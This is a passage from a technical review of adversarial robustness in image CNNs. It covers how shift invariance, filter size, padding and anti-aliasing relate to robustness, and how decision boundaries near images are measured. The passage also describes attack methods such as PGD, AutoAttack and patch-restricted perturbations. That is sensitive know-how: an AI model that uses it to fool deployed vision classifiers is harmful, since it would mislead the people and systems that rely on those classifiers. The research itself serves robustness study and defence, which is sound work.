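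The theorem about mean brightness cannot explain the result for waves. Every wave has a mean of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the classes. The CNN must have used a nonlinear feature, such as the strength of each frequency, and this gave it a wider margin than the fully connected network.

Shift invariance alone also does not force a margin as small as 0.033 on the random vectors. If the vectors have length 1, two random vectors with 2,000 values are about 1.3 apart even after the best possible alignment. A classifier that gives each signal the class of the nearest shifted copy of any training vector is shift-invariant, and its boundary would be roughly 0.67 from each training vector, about twenty times as far as the CNN's. The small margin therefore reflects the features that the CNN learned.

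The fully connected network's boundary distance also fell far short of the largest possible. For 2n unit vectors at right angles to each other, the best linear classifier has a boundary distance of 1/√(2n), which is 0.100, 0.071 and 0.050 for the three values of n. The measured distances for random vectors were slightly larger.

Singla and colleagues used a third dataset to test whether the number of dimensions by itself affects robustness. They gave all vectors in a class a shared component of length p, which keeps the classes apart however many vectors there are. They used only a fully connected network, because they could not control the margin between shifted copies. As n rose from 50 to 200, the distance fell from 0.106 to 0.060 with p = 0, but only from 0.181 to 0.170 with p = 0.3. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness by adding dimensions in a way that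 also narrows the margin.

### Separating weight sharing from small filters

Caro and colleagues tested the effects of small filters and weight sharing separately by comparing three kinds of layer:

- Local convolution has small filters with shared weights.
- Full-size convolution has shared weights, but each filter is as large as the image.
- A locally connected layer has small filters with separate weights at each position.

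They trained networks of each kind on five sets of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and computed adversarial perturbations with PGD. For each perturbation they found the half-power frequency, below which half of the perturbation's energy lies. They did the same for the network's weights, but for nonlinear networks they used the gradient of the output with respect to the image in place of the weights.

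Local convolutions had higher half-power frequencies than full-size ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, for both weights and perturbations. Locally connected networks also differed clearly from local convolutions with the same filter size. The pattern did not hold on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful fine detail in those images. When they varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of energy at high frequencies fell as the filters grew, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

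A second experiment tested which patterns each kind of network learns most easily. Caro and colleagues hid an artificial signal in every CIFAR-10 training and test image. The signal was a random pattern, different for each class and confined to low, medium or high spatial frequencies, so a network could identify the class from it alone. The table gives test accuracy for three-layer linear networks.

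| Layer | No hidden signal | Low frequency | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local convolution | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Locally connected | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Full-size convolution | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |

The high-frequency signal raised accuracy by 56 points with local convolutions, which combine small filters with weight sharing. The gain was 13 points with locally connected layers, which have small filters but no weight sharing, and 1 point with full-size convolutions, which share weights but lack small filters. Only the combination let the network use the signal almost perfectly. Depth also mattered, as a local convolutional network with one layer reached only 53.6%.

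This result fits the uncertainty argument, in which small filters cannot isolate a narrow band of low frequencies, but the argument is incomplete, because locally connected layers have equally small filters and used the signal much less. The test also measures what linear networks learn, not how close inputs are to the decision boundary, and a network can rely on fine detail and still need a large change before its label flips.

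In *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) measured robustness directly for several filter sizes and types of padding. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times for each combination. Besides zero and circular padding, they tried reflection, which mirrors the image at its edge, and replication, which repeats the outermost pixels. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard benchmark that runs several attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

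| Padding | 3×3 filters, ordinary training | 9×9 filters, ordinary training | 3×3 filters, adversarial training | 9×9 filters, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8.5 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| Reflection | 5.8 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 37.3 |
| Replication | 4.9 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 36.9 |
| Circular | 4.7 | 30.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 |

(The two kinds of training are not comparable with each other here. The adversarially trained networks faced larger perturbations, because perturbations of that size defeated nearly all the others.)

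With ordinary training and zero padding, enlarging the filters from 3×3 to 9×9 raised accuracy under attack by 31 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 2. This supports the idea that small filters make a CNN less robust. But the 9×9 filters also have nine times as many weights and larger receptive fields, so the gain may not come from a weaker preference for fine detail. After adversarial training, filter size made almost no difference.

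### Training for invariance

Another way to make a network more invariant is to train it on transformed images. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, trained CNNs on randomly rotated or shifted images, with a wider range of transformations for each successive network. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same under random transformations and under PGD attacks.

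On CIFAR-10, training the VGG-16 network on a wider range of rotations, shifts or both made it more invariant and less robust. In the network trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees, the share of labels that PGD left unchanged dropped by more than half when the attack could change each value by only 2/255. The average distance to the decision boundary also shrank. Adversarial training with larger perturbations also made networks less invariant. Networks with built-in equivariance to rotation showed the same pattern.

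The number of attack steps does not seem to explain this trade-off. In the paper's supplementary material, Kamath and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks with 10, 20 and 100 steps. With more steps, accuracy under attack fell from 45.1% to 43.3% for the network trained without rotations and from 33.1% to 32.7% for the one trained with them, so the gap narrowed only slightly.

The next table gives VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The rotations are random and can take any angle, and the attack changes each value by up to 8/255.

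| Training | Unaltered images | Rotated images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| With rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial with rotations | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Rotations first, then both in gradually harder steps | 66.6 | 63.0 | 37.2 |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points and ordinary accuracy by 25. Of the images each network originally classified correctly, 56% stayed correct under attack when the network was trained without rotations, and 60% when it was trained with them. The loss under attack in these two networks therefore came from a harder classification task, and there was no sign that correctly classified images had become easier to attack. The networks without adversarial training are better evidence of a trade-off, because Kamath and colleagues measured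 how often the attack changed a label, whether or not the label was correct.

Rotations may also teach a network different features. In *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) used greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes to identify the spatial frequencies that a trained network needs to keep its accuracy. Adversarial training made networks rely more on low frequencies, while training on rotated images made them rely more on high ones. Training on shifted images had no clear overall effect in either direction. The conflict that Kamath and colleagues found for rotations may therefore have a different cause from the one they found for shifts.

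Their paper also proves a trade-off, but the proof does not isolate invariance. In its statistical model, one value matches the label, 1 or −1, with probability p, and the transformations never move it. Each of the other d values is only faintly related to the label, and the transformations shift these values circularly. An attacker who can change each value by 4/√d can make the faint values of one class look exactly like those of the other. The theorem states that a classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − η under this attack has an accuracy of at most

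ηp/(1 − p)

on shifted inputs. The supplement derives the same limit for inputs that have not moved at all. The conflict is therefore between robustness and accuracy in general, as in the earlier proof by Tsipras and colleagues on which the theorem builds.

The theorem also allows a classifier to have both properties. A classifier that uses only the value that never moves is correct with probability p, both on shifted inputs and under attack. If p is 0.9, its accuracy is 90% in both cases.

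### Stability to deformation and sensitivity to noise

Small deformations are closer to what happens to real objects than circular shifts are. A smooth deformation moves each part of an image by a slightly different amount, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared a network's response to such deformations with its response to random noise. They defined

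R = (mean squared change in output after deformation)/(mean squared change in output after noise),

where the noise has the same L2 length as the average change that the deformations make to the pixel values. In most of their tests, the deformations moved pixels by about one pixel. Petrini and colleagues report medians in place of means for most results.

Before training, R was close to 1, so the networks responded about equally to both. After training, R was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern CNNs. Fully connected networks and LeNet, a small early CNN, gained little or no relative stability. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, test error was approximately 0.2√R, so an R of 0.01 corresponded to an error of about 2%.

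R can fall because a network responds less to deformation or because it responds more to noise. Petrini and colleagues measured the two separately and found that sensitivity to noise always rose with the size of the training set, while sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others. They attribute the rise in noise sensitivity to the steep gradients that an accurate network needs near the decision boundary. If the network ignores differences due to deformation, two images from different classes may differ very little in other ways, so its output has to change quickly between them.

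Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, traced part of the increase in noise sensitivity to pooling. A convolution whose filter weights are all equal averages its inputs, so a network can learn to pool even without a pooling layer. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother and closer to averaging filters. Shuffling the connections between channels, which leaves each filter intact, removed only part of the network's relative stability to deformation. Tomasini and colleagues conclude that trained networks gain stability both by pooling over positions and by combining channels.

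Averaging normally reduces noise because positive and negative values cancel, but ReLU prevents this by removing the negative values. Suppose noise adds either 1 or −1 at each of 16 positions with equal probability. The sum is typically about 4 in size. If ReLU first sets every −1 to 0, the sum is about 8. With 64 positions, the sums are about 8 without ReLU and 32 with it. As the pooling area grows, the summed noise therefore grows much faster with ReLU than without it.

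Tomasini and colleagues worked out the rates using a simple task, deciding whether two bright pixels on an empty background were close together. If A is the width over which the network has spread the response to a single pixel, the squared sensitivity to noise, relative to the typical difference between two images, grows in proportion to A. The sensitivity to deformation falls as 1/A² without strides, but only as 1/A on a related task in a network whose stride equals its filter width. Small trained CNNs followed these rates through most of their early layers.

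These studies found a link between learned pooling and sensitivity to noise, but the noise they used was random. For very small random noise, the typical change in a score is proportional to the length of its gradient, which also appears in the formula for boundary distance. However, the noise in these experiments was not very small, and boundary distance also depends on the gap between the scores. A network with steeper gradients can still have a more distant boundary if its score gaps have grown by a larger factor than its gradients.

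### Aliasing and padded borders

Research on aliasing is more favourable to invariance. Blurring before subsampling makes a network more stable under shifts, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that it also helps on corrupted photographs. With data augmentation, their anti-aliased ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 76.1% for the previous best comparable method for corrupted images. It also outperformed that method in 9 of the 15 categories of ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions.

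Resistance to such corruptions may not carry over to adversarial perturbations. Grabinski and co-authors studied adversarial robustness more directly in two 2022 papers, *Aliasing and Adversarial Robust Generalization of CNNs* and *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, which Gavrikov and Keuper cite as evidence that the way a CNN subsamples affects its robustness. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* proposes a pooling method to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a failure of adversarial training in which a network learns to resist the attack used in training but remains vulnerable to others. The method could help by making adversarial training more reliable, so its benefit does not show that an ordinarily trained network would gain as much from better sampling.

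Padding is another departure from ideal convolution. When Gavrikov and Keuper averaged the perturbations that had fooled their networks, they found irregularities at the image borders, where filters overlap the padding. The pattern depended heavily on the attack. Under an L-infinity limit, the gradient-based attack APGD-CE changed border pixels more than others, while Square, which makes random changes without gradients, changed them less. Perturbations with an L2 limit were concentrated in the centre. Adversarial training removed most of the irregularities under the L-infinity limit.

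The extra changes at the border do not mean that padding causes the vulnerability. Removing all padding from an ordinarily trained network with 3×3 filters lowered its accuracy under APGD-CE from 15.2% to 9.8% with an L-infinity limit, and from 26.9% to 16.9% with an L2 limit. Removing the padding also shrank the feature maps. When Gavrikov and Keuper enlarged the images to restore the maps to their original size, accuracy on unaltered images recovered almost completely, but accuracy under these attacks fell to 0.2% and 3.0%.

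Circular padding gave the lowest AutoAttack accuracy for every filter size and both kinds of training. This could support Singla and colleagues, because circular padding makes each unstrided convolution exactly equivariant to circular shifts. However, reflection and replication padding lack that property, and they also gave lower robustness than zero padding with ordinary training and 3×3 filters. Gavrikov and Keuper did not measure shift consistency, so their results cannot establish how much of the difference comes from invariance.

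### Why the findings clash

The padding experiment on MNIST and the training experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that increasing invariance reduces robustness, but the work on aliasing suggests that better sampling, which also increases invariance, can improve robustness.

The studies disagree partly because they used different types of perturbation. Vasconcelos et al. tested natural corruptions, Petrini et al. and Tomasini et al. tested random noise, and Singla et al. and Kamath et al. searched for adversarial perturbations. A blur can protect against noise without moving the nearest decision boundary very far. The number of attack steps seems less important, at least for the two networks on which Kamath et al. varied it.

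Training also explains some of the differences in robustness between architectures. In Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments, the large benefit of wider filters disappeared after adversarial training, so a result for one kind of training may not hold for the other. But circular padding was the least robust padding option under both, which suggests that training does not explain every difference.

The kind of invariance probably matters most. In the padding experiment, Singla and colleagues started with a network that could use the exact position of every stroke and ended with one that could not use position at all. Anti-aliasing modifies a network that already shares its weights and pools over positions. It removes an accidental dependence on which positions the stride keeps, so the network loses much less useful information.

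Removing this dependence can increase the distance to the decision boundary. In a feature map with eight positions, a stride of 2 followed by global average pooling gives four positions a weight of 1/4 and the other four a weight of 0, so the gradient of the average has a length of 0.5. With the three-tap blur and circular padding, all eight positions have a weight of 1/8, and the length is about 0.35. If the map contains no fine detail, both methods give the same average, but the smallest change that moves it by a given amount is about 1.4 times as long with the blur, or twice as long in two dimensions.

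The blurred average is also exactly invariant to circular shifts, so invariance and robustness increase together in this linear example. This agrees with the theorem of Singla and colleagues, in which equal weights give the widest margin when all shifts must receive the same label. Invariance reduces robustness only relative to a classifier that may treat positions differently. In a deep network, ReLU and further training could change the size of the robustness gain or remove it.

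Adaptive sampling could help separate the two effects. It also makes the average exactly invariant, but it keeps one of the two sets of positions without blurring, so the gradient in this example still has a length of 0.5. Researchers could train three otherwise identical CNNs, one with an ordinary stride, one with adaptive sampling and one with blurring, then measure boundary distances with a strong attack. If only blurring increased the distance, the benefit would come from smoothing. If adaptive sampling reduced the distance, that would be evidence that invariance itself brings the decision boundary closer.

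## Measurements of the decision boundary near real images

An attack that fools a network on most images shows that the decision boundary is close to those images, but it does not show the boundary's shape there. The boundary may be close in one direction or in many, and it may be flat or curved. The shape matters for localized changes because a patch can move an image in only a few of the possible directions. Several research groups have measured the boundary around individual images.

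### Finding a surface with 3,071 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the decision boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer. A two-dimensional slice is easy to plot, but the boundary's appearance depends heavily on which slice is chosen. The review by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shows the boundary near an image as strongly curved in some slices and flat in others. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is far from the image.

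Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured many directions around each image in four steps:

1. They search for the smallest change that alters the label and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search minimizes 1/L + κ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change, L is a loss that rises as the correct class becomes less probable, and κ sets the weight given to length.
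2. They repeat the search up to 50 times, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.
3. They pick 100 random directions between those already found and locate the boundary along each by repeated halving.
4. They compute the curvature at points on the boundary.

As with DeepFool, the resulting distances are upper bounds.

A flat boundary provides a baseline for the second step. If it lies at distance D, a direction at an angle θ to the shortest path reaches it after a distance of D/cos θ. For directions at right angles to one another, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most k² such directions can reach the boundary within a distance of kD. If the first direction is the shortest path, all the others run parallel to the boundary and never meet it.

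*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) estimated how many orthogonal directions lead to misclassified images, but Paiton and colleagues object that its method clipped pixel values to the valid range after finding the directions. The changes (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) to two pixels are orthogonal, but if both pixels start at 0.9, clipping the results at 1 turns the changes into (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.3), which are not. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained exactly orthogonal. This makes the earlier dimension counts unreliable, though directions that are not orthogonal can still span a space of many dimensions.

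*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) measures the volume of the decision boundary near the data, which is analogous to the length of a border on a map. A more complex boundary should have a larger volume. This volume describes overall complexity, but not how far away the boundary is in a given direction.

### Curvature and its sign

A circle of radius r has a curvature of 1/r, and a straight line has a curvature of 0. A surface can bend differently in different directions. For example, a cylinder of radius r has a curvature of 1/r around its axis and 0 along it. These values, the largest and smallest, are its principal curvatures. A decision boundary for CIFAR-10 has 3,071 principal curvatures, each in a direction within the surface that is orthogonal to the others.

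Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, give the curvature in a direction v along the boundary as

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where F is the score gap and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. If F(x) = 4 − x₁² − x₂², the class region is a disc of radius 2. H has −2 in both diagonal places and the gradient has length 4 at the edge, so κ = −1/2.

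The sign of the curvature shows whether the boundary wraps around the image, as it does for an image inside the disc, or bulges towards it, as it does for an image outside. With this formula, the curvature for the image's own class is negative when the boundary wraps around the image. Paiton and colleagues use the opposite sign convention.

Curvature matters more when an attacker can change only part of the image. Suppose the boundary is at a distance of 1, all gradient entries are equally large, and the attacker controls a 4×4 patch of a CIFAR-10 image. If the boundary is flat, the attacker needs a change of length 8 to reach it. In their earlier work on random subspaces, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the best direction within the allowed set is the same for a spherical boundary as for a flat one, so only the length differs. If the boundary is a sphere of radius 32 that wraps around the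 image, a length of about 5 is enough. If a sphere of the same radius bulges towards the image, no change within the patch reaches it, because the radius would have to be at least 127 times the boundary distance.

### Connected regions and a few curved directions

The 2017 study by Fawzi and colleagues first tested whether a network's region for a class is in one piece. They used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet CNN, and tried to connect pairs of images with the same predicted label. They drew a straight line between the two images. If the line left the region, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point with that label and repeated the process on each half.

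The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs. In the other two, one image was a photograph and the other was either an adversarially altered photograph from a different class or altered random noise. The procedure found a path for every pair, but it checks only sampled points along each line, so it could miss a short stretch outside the region.

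Straight lines between two photographs stayed inside the region about 80% of the time, but random mixtures of five or more photographs usually fell outside. The regions are therefore connected but not convex, and an image in a connected region can still be close to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and the boundary was strongly curved in only a few directions. Different images shared many of these directions. The researchers extracted shared directions from 100 training images, and the boundary near unseen images was also much more curved along these directions than along random ones.

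They collected the 200 most important shared directions and measured how much of various perturbations lay within them. The table gives these amounts as shares of squared length, calculated from the published length ratios.

| Perturbation | LeNet (%) | Network in Network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 41 | 36 |
| Random | 6 | 6 |
| Difference between two images | 1 | 1 |

Noise within these 200 directions also changed many more labels than equally strong noise at right angles to them, so these networks are most vulnerable in the curved directions. This is an observed association, since how easily an attack succeeds depends on the distance to the boundary, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out in their review that a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to reach than a flat one.

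The shared directions in which the boundary curved most looked like small striped patches, similar to the filters in a CNN's first layer. This suggests that some sensitive patterns occupy only a small part of the image. However, Fawzi and colleagues tested noise in all 200 directions together and did not measure the distance to the boundary along any single patch-like direction.

The curvature values are in some doubt. Paiton and colleagues tested several published formulas on a sphere of radius r, whose principal curvatures should be 1/r. One from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis gave large errors because its projection onto the boundary does not first scale the gradient to length 1. The same projection appears in the 2017 study, although that study's formula for a single direction is correct. If the scaling is missing only from the printed formula, the results are unaffected.

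(The test was harsher than necessary on a formula by Poole and colleagues. Its average error was always 1/r divided by the number of dimensions, which is what one extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface would produce. The other values appear to be correct.)

### How the boundary follows the training data

If a network is sensitive to certain directions because they help with its task, changing the training images should change which directions it is sensitive to. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) tested this with a version of DeepFool that searches only within a chosen set of directions.

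The first experiment used artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which only one direction separated the classes and the rest contained noise. For a fully connected network, the median distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction and 12.4 when the change could use any combination of the other 99.

For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of patterns ranging from broad to fine, and measured the distance to the decision boundary separately for blocks of these patterns. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close for broad patterns and far for fine ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. Several CNN architectures trained on the same data showed similar trends. The differences disappeared when the researchers used random directions, as the random-subspace law predicts.

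These results agree with the filter experiments of Caro and colleagues, in which small filters encouraged reliance on fine detail for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST. The architecture may make fine detail easier to learn, but whether that detail is useful depends on the data.

To separate the data's influence from the architecture's, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained the same kinds of network. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances largely reversed, so the boundary was now close for fine patterns. Small filters and weight sharing had therefore not determined the network's sensitivity to broad patterns.

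They also trained a DenseNet-121, a CNN with many connections between layers, on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. Its boundary distances for fine patterns were much larger than after training on unfiltered images. It classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the network trained on unfiltered images. The latter classified only 27.5% of filtered images correctly, because removing fine detail moved many of them across its boundaries.

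In a further experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 together, and it reached 57% accuracy on the high-frequency images. After 30 more passes through only the low-frequency images, that accuracy fell to chance level, 10%, and the boundary moved far from the images in high-frequency directions. Another 30 passes through both versions raised the accuracy to 59% and brought the boundary close again.

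Changing a few training images can also move the boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels, then briefly continued training a ResNet-18. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the directions of the original perturbations. It moved much less around 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

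The boundary therefore tends to be far from an image in directions that the task does not need, and close in directions that help separate the classes. This offers another explanation for a close boundary, because a network can be sensitive to a pattern that predicts the label in the training set even if shift invariance does not directly contribute.

### Up to 50 directions around each image

Fawzi and colleagues measured the decision boundary's curvature at the nearest crossing, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured distances to the boundary in directions fixed in advance. Paiton and colleagues looked for the directions in which the boundary is closest to each image. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly.

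The networks were a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16, a larger network from the same family. Each had one version trained normally and one trained adversarially. The ResNet-50's adversarial training used perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. The search found 50 orthogonal directions for every image.

The next table shows how many of the 100 images changed label within a given L2 length along the first and tenth directions. Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, and dividing these by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the counts.

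| L2 length | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25 is very faint when spread over the whole image. With ordinary training, 89 of the 100 images had at least ten orthogonal directions in which a change of this size crossed the decision boundary.

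A single flat boundary can be crossed in at most six mutually orthogonal directions within 2.5 times its shortest distance. For at least 43 images, the first crossing was more than 0.1 away and the tenth was within 0.25, less than 2.5 times as far. The boundary around these images must therefore bend or consist of several surfaces, unless the search badly missed the nearest crossing.

Several boundary surfaces plausibly lie around an image, because with ordinary training, the 50 directions around it usually led to more than one other class. Each pair of classes has its own boundary, and nearly flat boundaries can meet at corners around the image.

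The boundary was also close in directions between those the search found. As the number of directions grew, the average distance to the boundary rose smoothly but more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the increase came with the first few directions. If the boundary were flat, half of random directions in a 50-dimensional subspace would lead away from it. Among the other half, the median distance to the boundary would be about ten times the shortest.

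These averages favour short distances because Paiton and colleagues discarded directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid range of pixel values, and a longer change is more likely to leave that range. They kept at least 40% of the sampled directions for the network with ordinary training and at least 60% for the one with adversarial training. In a minority of cases, the boundary also extended much farther between the directions than along them.

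Results on MNIST were less clear. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the 500 test images. For the network with ordinary training, 90% of the directions sampled in six-dimensional subspaces reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so they have little room to darken or lighten, respectively. Five networks trained from different random starting points nevertheless gave similar results, with less variation between networks than between images.

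### Which way the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary at points in ten directions around each of 50 images. The boundaries of ReLU networks are flat pieces that meet at creases, where the usual curvature formulas do not apply. The researchers therefore trained ResNet-50 networks with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. This change had little effect on accuracy, with or without attacks.

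At every boundary point, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It was more curved within the subspaces found by the search than in random subspaces, which agrees with the link between curvature and vulnerability in the 2017 study. It also had a higher mean curvature near adversarial examples than between pairs of unaltered test images.

The two studies seem to disagree about which way the boundary bends on average. Both report that curvature near images tends to be negative in networks with ordinary training, but their sign conventions are opposite. Negative curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image under the 2017 study's formula, but that it bulges towards the image under Paiton and colleagues' convention. The disagreement could come from differences between the networks or from a sign error in one of the calculations.

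Wrapping and several bulging surfaces that meet at corners would both produce many close crossings, so the crossings alone do not show which shape the boundary has. The difference could be large for a patch, as the sphere example showed. A test could follow each patch's best direction to the actual crossing and compare it with the crossing expected from a flat boundary.

### Effects of adversarial training

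Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images. In the ResNet-50 results above, the first crossing was within 0.5 for all 100 images with ordinary training but for only 28 with adversarial training. The boundary also became flatter, especially near the images, and its distance varied less between the directions found by the search. The directions around an image led to a more even mix of other classes for eight of the ten original classes in the ResNet-50, but for only six in the larger network.

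Flatness may contribute to robustness. The review by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cites methods that penalize curvature during ordinary training and achieve robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. This is stronger evidence than an association between curvature and vulnerability, but penalizing curvature can also change the gradient and the gap between class scores.

Adversarial training can increase the distance to the decision boundary in directions that its perturbations hardly use. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the training perturbations consisted mostly of broad patterns, but the distance increased most for fine ones. They suggest that slightly perturbing the training images can hide a feature from the network, so that it learns to separate the classes differently.

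In Paiton and colleagues' experiments, the training method affected the boundary much more than the architecture did. The ResNet-50 and the WideResNet had similar boundary distances after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the WideResNet had larger distances than the ResNet-50, but the difference between the networks was smaller than the difference between ordinary and adversarial training. The WideResNet's adversarial training also used different settings, which may account for part of its advantage.

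Both architectures are CNNs with shared weights and residual connections, so the comparison omits the architectural differences that matter most for shift invariance. It does not include a fully connected network, a vision transformer, or a CNN that differs only in how it subsamples, so it cannot show that shift invariance has little effect on boundary distance.

### Pockets, protrusions and broad regions

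Researchers have proposed different accounts of where adversarial examples lie. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the examples occupy isolated pockets. Yu and colleagues suggested in 2019 that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. Others argue that the examples fill broad, continuous regions. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) summarizes earlier evidence for this view, in which the regions span many dimensions and lie near natural images but rarely contain any.

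The measurements suggest that adversarial examples lie in broad regions. Fawzi and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs, each made up of an adversarial example and an ordinary image with the same predicted label, and connected every pair by a continuous path along which the label did not change. No such path would exist if the adversarial examples were in isolated pockets. If they were in narrow protrusions, the distance to the boundary would increase sharply as the direction moved away from the adversarial one, but Paiton and colleagues usually found only a gradual increase.

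Neither study can rule out pockets or protrusions elsewhere. The searches are designed to find nearby crossings, and 50 directions are less than 2% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Repeated halving locates one change of label along a line, so it can miss a narrow pocket.

Broad regions are also compatible with robustness to random noise. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation's projection onto a given 50-dimensional subspace is only about one-eighth as long as the perturbation itself. Noise must therefore be about eight times as long as a change confined to that subspace to move the image as far within it.

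### Changes confined to part of the image

The distances above are L2 lengths of perturbations that could alter any pixel, and even the experiments on spatial frequency used patterns that cover the whole image. These measurements therefore give little direct evidence of how large a change to one region must be to cross the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used their restricted DeepFool search only for frequencies and random directions, but it could also be applied to the pixels of a patch at each position.

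Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted PGD to randomly chosen pixel values. They tested a small CNN on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. The success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(m/d) under an L2 limit and on εm/d under an L-infinity limit, where m is the number of values the attacker controls, d is the total number of values, and ε is the limit on the size of the change. The L2 result matches the random-subspace law. Under an L-infinity limit, an attacker who controls 1% of the values must change each one about 100 times as much as an attacker who controls all of them to reach the same success rate.

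Both rates follow from a flat boundary, so the results support the first-order formula for restricted distance. Success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled fewer than about 10% of the values. As with random subspaces, though, this result does not apply directly to patches.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) provides a guarantee that also covers non-random subspaces. If there is a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, and the subspace reliably contains at least a fraction α of the gradient's length, a change within the subspace of 2/α times the ordinary boundary distance is enough to cross the boundary. For a 4×4 patch on a CIFAR-10 image with equal gradient entries, α is 1/8, so a change of 16 times the ordinary distance is guaranteed to be enough, compared with 8 times for a flat boundary.

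The closest measurement for contiguous regions comes from Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*. They attacked three ImageNet CNNs, changing only a central square, an outer frame or randomly selected pixels. Each step of the attack changed every pixel value in the chosen region by about 1/255, following the sign of the gradient. They kept only the altered images that also fooled a second network. The table gives the average L2 length of the changes when each region covered about 17% of the image.

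| Attacked network → second network | Central square | Random pixels | Outer frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → VGG-16 | 6.55 | 8.11 | 9.86 |
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 5.33 | 7.41 | 10.1 |
| VGG-16 → AlexNet | 4.01 | 5.20 | 6.07 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 3.41 | 4.43 | 4.64 |
| ResNet-50 → AlexNet | 3.54 | 4.59 | 4.77 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 2.79 | 3.81 | 4.32 |

Changes in the frame were on average 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as changes in the centre, even though both regions had about the same number of pixels. The lengths varied widely between images, and the selection could leave different images for different regions.

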